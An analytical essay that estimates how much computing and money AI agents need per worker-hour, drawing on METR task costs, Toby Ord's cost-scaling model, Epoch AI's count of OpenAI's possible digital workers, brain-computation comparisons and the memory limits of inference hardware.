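|---|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | $2.90 |
| Output and new input, at Konrad's ratio | 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 28 cents |
| Output only | 17 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 5 cents |

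The middle row is the best estimate of the arithmetic the work requires, although its ratio comes from one developer's agents. The servers probably did an amount of arithmetic closer to the top row in 2024. The RE-Bench paper says that proper caching could make the runs much cheaper, so METR evidently paid full price for much of the repeated text.

The chip has to store cached text and fetch it from memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. In Konrad's price list, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, but it still made up 41% of the bill. If the RE-Bench models had the same price ratios, caching of this kind would have cut the $123 to between $30 and $40, or about $4 to $5 an hour.

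### The price of a successful run

Kwa and colleagues compared costs over a much wider range of 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of eight hours or more. They valued the human's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than 10% as much as the human, or under $14.36 for each hour the human would have taken.

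This finding is based on a count of runs, so a success on a one-minute task has the same weight as one on an eight-hour task, and the models succeeded far more often on the short tasks. It is therefore good evidence that AI was cheap on the tasks it could do in early 2025, but weak evidence about the price of a full day's work.

In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed uses the METR results to estimate how many workers the world's chips could replace. The essay equates $80 of API spending with 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 an hour. It puts the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's AWS at twice that, so replacing one worker takes half an H100. At that rate, Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents, could do the work of 8 million people, less than 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers.

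The calculation implies an H100 price of about $12 an hour, close to the most expensive listing Spheron found in July 2026. At $2.50 an hour, $6 buys 2.4 H100-hours, so the same 4 million chips would replace 1.7 million people.

The 13-hour figure is also doubtful. It probably comes from dividing the $1,855 paid to each RE-Bench expert by Google's $143.61 an hour, which gives 12.9, but the experts worked for eight hours. The $80 spread over eight hours is $10 an hour, which buys 4 H100-hours at $2.50 each.

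A third problem, which has the opposite effect, is that the $6 is an API price and so includes the developer's margin. If chip rent made up a fifth of that price, the $6 would cover $1.20 of rent, or about 0.5 H100-hours, and the essay's answer could be about right by accident. A fifth is plausible, since Ornn found that a suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed one. However, the margins on the models METR tested aren't public.

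Kwa and colleagues' total computing use allows a rough check that doesn't rely on prices. They estimate that all their inference, including preliminary experiments, took about 50,000 H100-hours. They ran 16 models about eight times on each of 170 tasks, or some 22,000 runs, which comes to 2.3 H100-hours per run. The timed human attempts averaged about 3.1 hours, which suggests roughly 0.7 H100-hours for each human hour attempted. This ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because the human attempts were spread over the tasks differently from the agents' runs.

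caseymilkweed also projected that falling inference costs would raise the replaceable share of knowledge workers to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. With costs falling tenfold a year, as the essay assumes, a fivefold error in the starting figure delays those dates by only about eight months.

### Paying for failed runs

An employer pays for every run, including the failures. If each RE-Bench attempt cost $123 and 11% of them passed, one pass would take about nine attempts and cost $1,100. That is 59% of the expert's $1,855, compared with 7% for a single attempt. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, since the pass mark was the experts' average and some of them missed it too. If o3's runs had cost the same, its 40% pass rate would have reduced the cost of one pass to about $310.

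Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the last one, which is often untrue. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Repeating the run helps only with the remaining third. A person has to do the tasks that the agent always fails, and the tokens spent on them are wasted.

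Someone also has to check which runs failed. RE-Bench has an automatic scorer, so an employer could launch nine agents and keep the best result, but most office work has no automatic scorer. Kwa and colleagues measured how long checking takes when they gave models some real problems from METR's own software. The software's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempted solution, which costs $8.40 at $143.61 an hour. Several of the problems would have taken the maintainers only five minutes to fix, at a cost of $12. If checking one of those takes 3.5 minutes, an agent has to succeed about 70% of the time to save any money, even if its tokens are free.

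*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that is cheaper per run can raise the total cost of a job if people spend longer correcting its work.

The number of tokens per human-hour depends just as much on which human is timed. On METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If an agent used 500,000 tokens on that repair, it would have used 6 million tokens per hour of the maintainer's time, or 370,000 per hour of the contractor's. METR recommends treating its task times as those of a new hire or freelancer, so the token counts in this section understate what it takes to replace an experienced employee on familiar work.

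### How costs grow with the length of the task

METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Longer tasks need more steps, and at each step the agent rereads a growing record of its work. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to fail.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the failures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with length:

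success rate = 2^(−t/h)

cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

Here t is the human duration of the task, h the agent's 50% horizon and c the cost of attempting one worker-hour. The second formula assumes that failed runs cost as much as successful ones and that attempts are independent. *Agent economics* gives the example of an agent with a one-hour horizon, which completes about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would need 16 attempts on average to complete a four-hour task, so the employer would pay for 64 hours' worth of attempted work to get four. If someone can split the task into four separate one-hour pieces and check each one, the agent needs only two attempts per piece on average, and the employer pays for eight hours' worth.

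Ord's model simplifies by assuming a constant risk of failure. *On economics of ASI agents* considers an alternative proposed by Hamilton, in which cost still rises faster than task length but less steeply than in Ord's model. The paper treats human checking, not computing, as the main cost of complex tasks.

In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest allowance until then, and estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Raising the allowance above 5 million tokens brought only modest gains. Divided by that time horizon, 5 million tokens is 1.9 million per worker-hour and 32 million is 12 million per worker-hour. RE-Bench's figure of 3.7 million falls between the two. The allowance was large partly because the scaffold used more tokens per action with this model, so METR warns against comparing token totals between models.

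In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a similar METR chart to estimate the cost of agents per worker-hour. The chart plots the horizon each model reached against the money spent per task, and Ord divided the spending by the horizon at different points on each curve. The hourly cost is lowest where extra spending stops bringing more than proportional gains in horizon. Beyond that point, each further minute of horizon costs more than the last.

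| Worker | Cheaper point, per worker-hour | Near the limit of its ability, per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 90-minute tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same |

For GPT-5, the total rises from about $10 for a 45-minute task to $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs 24 times as much. These are costs per attempt. Because the agent fails half the time at its horizon, each success costs at least twice as much.

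Ord suspected that the cost figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1. Such an error would weaken his comparisons with human wages and between developers. It wouldn't affect the ninefold rise in GPT-5's hourly cost between short and long tasks, because a wrong price changes both figures by the same proportion. That rise is better supported than his broader conclusion that hourly costs are growing exponentially across model generations, because he had few models and didn't plot their costs against release dates.

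Ord's figures are compatible with Kwa and colleagues' finding that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would, because the two analyses cover different tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted successes on tasks of every length, most of them well within the models' ability, while Ord looked at tasks at the limit of each model's ability. An employer who gives agents only short, easy tasks would pay prices like those Kwa and colleagues found.

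In reply to Ord's conclusion, a contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth twice as much. If an AI that can finish a week-long project is worth far more than one that can do forty hour-long jobs, customers may pay more per hour. This is a reasonable point about price, but it doesn't change the amount of computing needed per worker-hour.

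The human durations become less reliable as tasks get longer. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The revised set of tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. That change alone would cut GPT-5's cost per worker-hour by more than a third if spending per task stayed the same.

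A newer METR measure compares what people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement, rather than using task durations. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reported the results in August 2026. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed took contributors about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but called the estimate very uncertain. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run on tokens and experiments. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 made no real progress.

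The budget at which an agent and a human achieved equal results ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. The agent is the cheaper researcher only below that budget. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, nearly three times the length of an RE-Bench task. METR hadn't tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already available when The Decoder reported the results.

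## Epoch AI's count of digital workers at OpenAI

Given a measured number of tokens per worker-hour, a researcher can convert the tokens a developer's chips produce in a day into an equivalent number of human workers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). They estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They called this a speculative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do.

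Epoch AI was interested in economic growth. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and the economy could grow many times faster than it does today. How close the world is to that depends partly on how many AI workers existing chips can run.

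### OpenAI's daily supply of tokens

Denain, Ho and Sevilla used reporting by The Information to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with a 90% range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments.

They assumed that the chips ran at 4-bit precision where the hardware allowed it and at 8-bit otherwise, with a utilisation of 5 to 30%. This gave about 10^25 useful FLOP a day. The figure is easy to check for H100s at 8-bit precision:

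480,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day at full speed

A total of 10^25 is 12% of that, or 24% of the 16-bit peak.

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time. Denain, Ho and Sevilla guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by the FLOP per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which they gave as 10 to 100 trillion.

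They also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. They assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, and a further quarter as many tokens from customers who reach the models through the API:

4 × 10^9 × 4,000 × 1.25 = 2 × 10^13, or 20 trillion tokens a day

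The message length is the weakest number here. A message of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than most chatbot replies, so the average presumably includes hidden reasoning or earlier conversation that the model rereads. At 1,000 tokens per message, the total would be only 5 trillion tokens.

Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Denain, Ho and Sevilla cited the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025. That is about 32 trillion a day, slightly less than the 35 trillion they calculated. The comparison confirms little more than the order of magnitude, since Google's products differ from OpenAI's.

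The hardware approach estimates how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce, while the message approach estimates actual output. At 245 billion FLOP per token, the geometric midpoint of the range for GPT-5, 10^25 FLOP would produce about 41 trillion tokens, twice the number from message counts. Some of this difference may be real, because a provider keeps spare chips for busy hours and also runs other models. Capacity is the more natural basis for estimating how many workers OpenAI could deploy, and using it alone would roughly double the answer.

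### Human thinking speed in tokens

To turn tokens into workers, Denain, Ho and Sevilla first estimated how many tokens a person gets through in a working day. They decided against counting the words people speak or write, since people think much more than they say. Instead they used a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to:

380 × 60 × 8 / 0.75 = 243,000 tokens

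They rounded this to 240,000, or 30,000 tokens an hour. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The answer depends heavily on which human speed one chooses. The table applies the same division to the other speeds that forecasters have used.

| Human speed | Words per minute | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 54 | 35,000 | 550 million |
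| Inner speech (Aschenbrenner) | 77 | 49,000 | 390 million |
| Reading | 240 | 150,000 | 120 million |
| Thinking (Denain, Ho and Sevilla) | 380 | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Thinking (Davidson, AI 2027) | 600 | 380,000 | 49 million |

All five rows depend on the assumption that a model's token does as much work as a token of human thought. Denain, Ho and Sevilla doubted this, so they made a second estimate using METR's timed tasks.

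### Tokens on timed tasks

On a METR software task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

By this measure, GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens to do an hour of human work as a person thinks in that hour. Stewart Hunter and Taylor's factor of capabilities per token is therefore between 0.03 and 0.3, at least for software work that GPT-5 can do. This is well above their example of 0.001.

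The range is also consistent with token use on METR's eight-hour research tasks, if we count only the tokens a model must process in full. Applying the ratio in Konrad's bill gives about 2.9 million such tokens per run, or 360,000 per worker-hour. If all reread tokens are included, the same runs used 3.7 million tokens per worker-hour, well above the range.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla assumed that every token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, which is far too much for reread text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored prompts in August 2026. If METR's counts for GPT-5 contained the same share, an hour of work would need only 15,000 to 150,000 fully processed tokens. OpenAI's chips could then do the arithmetic for more than six times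 as many workers, though they would still have to hold all the stored text in memory.

### How two estimates became 7 million

The thinking-speed estimate was 80 million workers, and the METR estimate was 2.4 to 24 million. Denain, Ho and Sevilla combined them into a median of 7 million but didn't give the weights in the text. The geometric mean of the METR range's endpoints is about 7.5 million, so the combined figure is close to the METR estimate alone. Weighting the two estimates equally on a logarithmic scale would have given about 24 million.

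That higher number is closer to Epoch AI's own summary. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*, a page that lists his articles, puts the workforce at "tens of millions" in the line under the post's title. The two versions differ by a factor of at least three, which is small compared with an interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Utilisation and computing per token could each vary sixfold, and tokens per worker-hour range from 30,000 to 1 million.

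The 7 million figure is the number of employees replaced, with each digital worker working eight hours a day. Because the chips run 24 hours a day, only about 2.3 million digital workers would be working at any moment.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla compared these digital workers with the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff. Unlike a company of 7 million people, though, the digital workers can't do every task a business requires. If AI could do 30% of the hours in every office job, the same output would cover that 30% for about 23 million people without fully replacing any of them.

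### The cost of one worker-hour

The median estimate can be expressed in the units of the earlier sections. Dividing the daily computing by the number of workers and the 28,800 seconds in an eight-hour day gives:

10^25 / (7 × 10^6 × 28,800) = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker

The chip time is:

480,000 × 24 / (7 × 10^6 × 8) = 0.21 H100-hours per worker-hour

At $2.80 per H100-hour, the rent comes to 58 cents. The next table gives the rent for each estimate, assuming the same chips and utilisation for the brain-based figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. The last column uses Denain, Ho and Sevilla's GPT-5 price of $10 per million output tokens.

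| Basis | Tokens per worker-hour | Workers, each with an eight-hour day | FLOP/s per worker | Rent per worker-hour | API price per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 80 million | 4 × 10^12 | 5 cents | 30 cents |
| METR tasks, low | 100,000 | 24 million | 1.5 × 10^13 | 17 cents | $1 |
| Combined median | 340,000 | 7 million | 5 × 10^13 | 58 cents | $3.40 |
| METR tasks, high | 1 million | 2.4 million | 1.5 × 10^14 | $1.70 | $10 |
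| One brain | – | 350,000 | 10^15 | $11.60 | – |

Denain, Ho and Sevilla gave only the API price for the METR tasks, $1 to $10, and compared it with the $50 to $100 that a software engineer might earn in an hour. Renting the GPUs to process the same tokens costs about a sixth of the API price. Renting 480,000 H100s costs $32 million a day, which works out to $1.70 per million tokens for the 19 trillion tokens, compared with an API price of $10 per million.

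Part of the sixfold gap is OpenAI's margin, and part is probably an artefact, because the $10 price applies only to tokens the model writes. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million tokens of new input. If the 340,000 tokens divide as they did in Konrad's bill, with about 4.8 tokens of new input for each one written, the API charge would be 94 cents plus a fee for stored text, which is much closer to the rent. The true margin depends on how many of GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks were output, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla left open.

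OpenAI also paid less than $2.80 an hour for its chips. Denain, Ho and Sevilla put its spending on computing at $13 billion in mid-2025. If that was an annual rate, OpenAI paid about $1.35 an hour for each of its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, slightly under the $1.45 to $1.95 that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year H100 contracts that October. At $1.35, the median worker-hour cost OpenAI 28 cents.

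### The comparison with the brain

Denain, Ho and Sevilla compared their result with the older method of dividing the available computing power by the amount one brain needs. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain needs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day could run about 116,000 such brains, which they rounded to 100,000. They described this as around 500 times smaller than their own estimate.

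The arithmetic doesn't support that, since seven million is 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded 116,000. A factor of 500 would imply about 50 million workers, which would also match the "tens of millions" in Epoch AI's summary. Both figures may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation that gave more weight to thinking speed.

Even 60 is too high, because it compares digital workers who work eight hours a day with brains that run around the clock. If the brains also worked eight hours a day, OpenAI's chips would have enough computing power for 350,000 of them, a twentieth of the 7 million digital workers. The computing power per worker differs by the same factor of 20, with 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain and 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a digital worker.

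A twentyfold gap is modest given how uncertain both figures are. The bottom of Epoch AI's confidence interval, 400,000 workers, is slightly above the 350,000 from the brain-based method. An agent would need as much computing as the brain if it fully processed about 7 million tokens per worker-hour. Agents used half that many on METR's eight-hour research tasks, counting all the text they reread, and METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 12 million per hour of its time horizon. So the two methods would nearly agree for long tasks on servers that didn't store and reuse earlier text.

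### Why a factor of twenty remains

The gap comes from two differences that partly cancel. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 8.4 tokens a second, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses roughly 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per token of thought. OpenAI's chips had about 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP available for each token they produced, around 225 times less. But GPT-5 used around 11 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, taking the median of 340,000 an hour. Dividing 225 by 11 gives a gap of about 20.

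Much of the brain's computing has nothing to do with the job. While a programmer reads an error message, their brain also keeps them upright, steers their eyes and regulates their breathing, and Carlsmith's figure covers all of it. If nine tenths of the brain's computing went to activities like these, the remaining tenth would be 10^14 FLOP/s and the gap would shrink to a factor of two. Nobody knows the right share, and office work requires some perception, since people need to see a screen and an agent that clicks through desktop software has to process images of it.

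The token-based figure is low for a different reason. It includes only work AI is good at. Denain, Ho and Sevilla noted that people can do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of inference computing. Such tasks have no token count, so the average excludes them, whereas the brain figure is for hardware that could do them too. Tasks near the limit of what AI can do are also expensive. In Ord's figures, GPT-5 cost about nine times as much per worker-hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute ones. Nine times the median would be 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about half the brain figure.

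This also means the average could rise as AI improves. A better model may use fewer tokens on each old task but also take on harder tasks that need far more tokens per hour. The estimated number of digital workers would then fall even though they had become more useful.

Finally, the amount of thinking a token represents varies by task. Denain, Ho and Sevilla gave the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. If a translator spends three hours on a 1,000-word text, that is 90,000 tokens of thought at 30,000 tokens an hour. A model can read the text and write the translation in about 2,700 tokens. On the METR tasks, however, the model uses several times more tokens than the person. No single ratio of human to machine tokens fits both cases, so Denain, Ho and Sevilla didn't want to rely entirely on either method.

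### Ten bits a second

Another way to compare human and machine thought is to measure how much information people produce. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. They found rates of the same order of magnitude in playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in about 10^9 bits a second.

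A token is about four characters, so at one bit per character, Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second equals 2.5 tokens a second, or 72,000 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would represent about 260 million workers, close to the top of Epoch AI's interval. A thinking speed of 380 words a minute is about 34 bits a second, more than three times Zheng and Meister's rate.

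This conversion is flawed because an action can contain very little information compared with the computing needed to choose it. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces less than 5 bits of information, perhaps after ten minutes of thought, and a chess program may examine millions of positions to make the same choice. Zheng and Meister treated it as a puzzle that a brain with billions of neurons acts so slowly. Their rate is evidence of how fast people produce output, but it puts no useful limit on the FLOP/s needed to match that output.

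The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the rate itself in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). They objected that it leaves out the largely unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep a person standing. Including this control would make the rate much higher.

They have a good case about the brain as a whole, but their objection makes the brain-based figure look less relevant to the cost of an AI office worker, because it draws attention to how much of the brain's activity controls a body that the AI doesn't have. Neither side offers a way to divide Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s between that activity and the thinking an employer pays for.

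### Larger fleets and later counts

Epoch AI has since revised its figures for OpenAI's hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% range for the later date of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the total grew at a constant percentage rate between the two dates, OpenAI had about 1.2 million at the end of September 2025, which supports the 1.1 million in the digital-worker estimate.

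OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, enough to run about 13 million digital workers at the same number of workers per chip. The five developers that Epoch AI tracked had a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the other four also used half for inference, the five could run about 45 million workers in total.

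| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Digital workers, if half the chips run inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4 million |

Holding workers per chip constant is a crude assumption. Later models may be larger than GPT-5, which would reduce the number, while better hardware and serving software would raise it. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agent work grew much faster than 8-bit FLOP/s.

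The personal website 01.me estimated that all the world's GPUs could run 6.8 million digital employees, assuming that each uses 100 tokens a second, close to the 94 implied by Epoch AI's median. That total is similar to Epoch AI's for OpenAI, but it counts employees all running at once, and the comparable figure for OpenAI is 2.3 million. The world's fleet was also far bigger than OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming*, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's FLOP/s. At a little over two H100s each, the world total would be around 19 million H100-equivalents.

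01.me's count implies about 36 tokens a second per H100-equivalent when spread over that total, compared with 460 in Epoch AI's estimate. Even if half the world's chips were training models, Epoch AI's figure would be more than six times as high. The disagreement is about how much text a chip can produce, since the two counts agree on how much text a worker needs. 01.me also estimated the number of workers from API revenue (about 8 million) and from electricity (about 15.4 million), and concluded that GPU supply was the tightest limit.

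In October 2026, Epoch AI published a new count based on the supply of memory chips. Fast memory limits the production of AI chips, so the count uses projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build, and then how many agents those chips could run (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Delays in building data centres could postpone full use of these chips.

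The 2025 estimate put OpenAI's 2.3 million active workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4.9 workers per H100-equivalent. AI 2027 projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If half of them ran agents at that ratio, there would be about 240 million active workers. This is less than 50% above the top of Epoch AI's new range, which is fairly close for two methods with such different starting points.

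However, the new count is of agents, while the 2025 estimate was of human equivalents. Li and Bye say the agents could easily log more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Running around the clock, 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The value of those hours depends on how much an agent gets done in each one. The 2025 estimate included an attempt to measure this with METR's tasks.

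How digital workers are used may matter more than how many there are. Denain, Ho and Sevilla pointed out that 7 million would be too few for explosive growth even if AI could fully replace people, because the world workforce is about a hundred times larger or more. But the leading AI developers had only about 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. If AI could do research, 1% of the 7 million would outnumber those employees seven to one, and might speed up AI development enough to increase the number of digital workers further. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of virtual researchers might achieve less than one would expect from their number, because someone has to divide a research problem among them, coordinate the work and combine the results. Dividing a supply of tokens by the tokens per worker leaves out this extra work, and METR's tasks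 don't measure it because one agent does each task alone.

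## How memory and context length limit the number of workers per chip

Epoch AI and 01.me roughly agreed on how much text an AI worker needs, but differed more than sixfold on how much text a chip can produce. Peak FLOP/s can't resolve this difference, because a chip writing text for one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data from its memory. The number of workers a chip can run depends mainly on how many jobs it handles at once and how much earlier text it must keep in memory for each one.

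### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt, which for an agent includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of its earlier steps. The chip can process thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic with them.

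Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates what this costs. In his simplest case, one chip holds the whole model and the conversations are short. The time for one decode step is then:

step time = max(N × s / M, 2 × N × b / P)

N is the number of parameters, and s is the number of bytes each one occupies. M is the memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can fetch per second), and P is the chip's peak FLOP/s. The batch size, b, is the number of conversations the chip extends by one token in each step. The first term is the time to fetch the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two.

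Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, occupies 70 gigabytes (GB) at 8-bit precision. An H100 chip reads memory at 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the model for each token. The arithmetic for one user's token takes 0.07 milliseconds. A chip serving one user therefore generates 47 tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. At $2.80 an hour for the chip, the tokens cost $16.50 per million.

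Once the chip has fetched the parameters, it can use them for other conversations too. On an H100, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching at a batch of about 300 conversations. Each step still takes 21 milliseconds, and the cost falls to 5.5 cents per million tokens. In larger batches the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

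Real servers don't reach this ideal. Erdil estimated that, for short conversations at practical speeds, decode uses only a fifth to a third as much of a chip's arithmetic capacity as prefill does. Tokens the model reads should therefore cost about a third as much as tokens it writes, and OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o roughly matched that ratio.

### The KV cache

Batching saves money because the conversations share the model's parameters, but each conversation also has its own KV cache, a stored record that lets the model avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. The chip has to fetch a conversation's entire cache for each new token, so a larger batch requires fetching more caches.

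Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of 360 kilobytes (KB) per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is common for a coding agent, has a cache of 36 GB. The parameters take up 244 GB, so with more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chips spend longer fetching caches than fetching parameters. Beyond that point, a bigger batch lowers the cost per token very little. Fetching the caches alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens if an H100 costs $2 an hour, as Erdil assumed, or $8.50 at $2.80 an hour.

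Developers have responded by shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, stores a compressed version that takes about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral's. In exchange, attention, the step that relates each new token to earlier ones, needs about four times as much arithmetic during decode. Erdil found that such models can hit the arithmetic limit instead of the memory limit at contexts as short as ten thousand tokens. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't be sure which limit applies to those models.

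### Fast copies or many copies

An operator can speed up a model by spreading it over several chips, since each chip then fetches only its share of the parameters. But the chips must exchange partial results several times in each of the model's many layers, and every exchange takes several microseconds even if the message is tiny. Past a certain number of chips, these delays add more time than the extra memory bandwidth saves.

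Erdil calculated that DeepSeek-V3 on H100s has a top speed of 215 tokens a second, with 14 chips serving a single conversation. In a more economical arrangement he calculated, 54 chips serve 247 conversations at 116 tokens a second each. At $2 per chip-hour, the fast arrangement costs about $36 per million tokens and the economical one about $1.10, so the user pays about 33 times as much for less than twice the speed.

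The economical arrangement generates about 530 tokens a second per chip. Epoch AI's count of digital workers uses a human thinking speed of 8.3 tokens a second. At that speed, one H100 can run 64 workers, each for about 4 cents an hour in rent.

A worker-hour takes the same number of tokens at any speed, so an employer with no deadline would do best with slow copies in large batches. API providers mostly sell faster service. To match the speeds they offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so customers would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed. If so, API prices include a large premium for speed, which is wasted on work that could run overnight.

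### A forecast of 300,000 copies

AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, makes the same trade-off between the speed and number of copies. Dean projected that in early 2027 a leading company would run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model to automate its research. Each copy would process 230 tokens a second, and together they would use 6% of the company's computing power, or 400,000 H100-equivalents.

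He assumed that the company would run them on 4,000 large inference chips of its own design. Each chip would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, at 720 TB a second, with 17.8 TB of memory. At 4-bit precision the model's parameters take up 5 TB. Dean set aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous uses, which leaves 11 TB for KV caches. He put the average context at 20,000 tokens, and the cache for one copy is then:

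20,000 tokens × 50,000 values × 250 layers × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes × 2 = 25 GB

The factor of 0.1 allows for a design that shares cached values within the model, and the factor of 2 is there because the key-value cache stores both keys and values. A chip therefore has room for 440 copies. In each step it must fetch all 16 TB of parameters and caches, which it can do 45 times a second, so each copy runs at 45 tokens a second.

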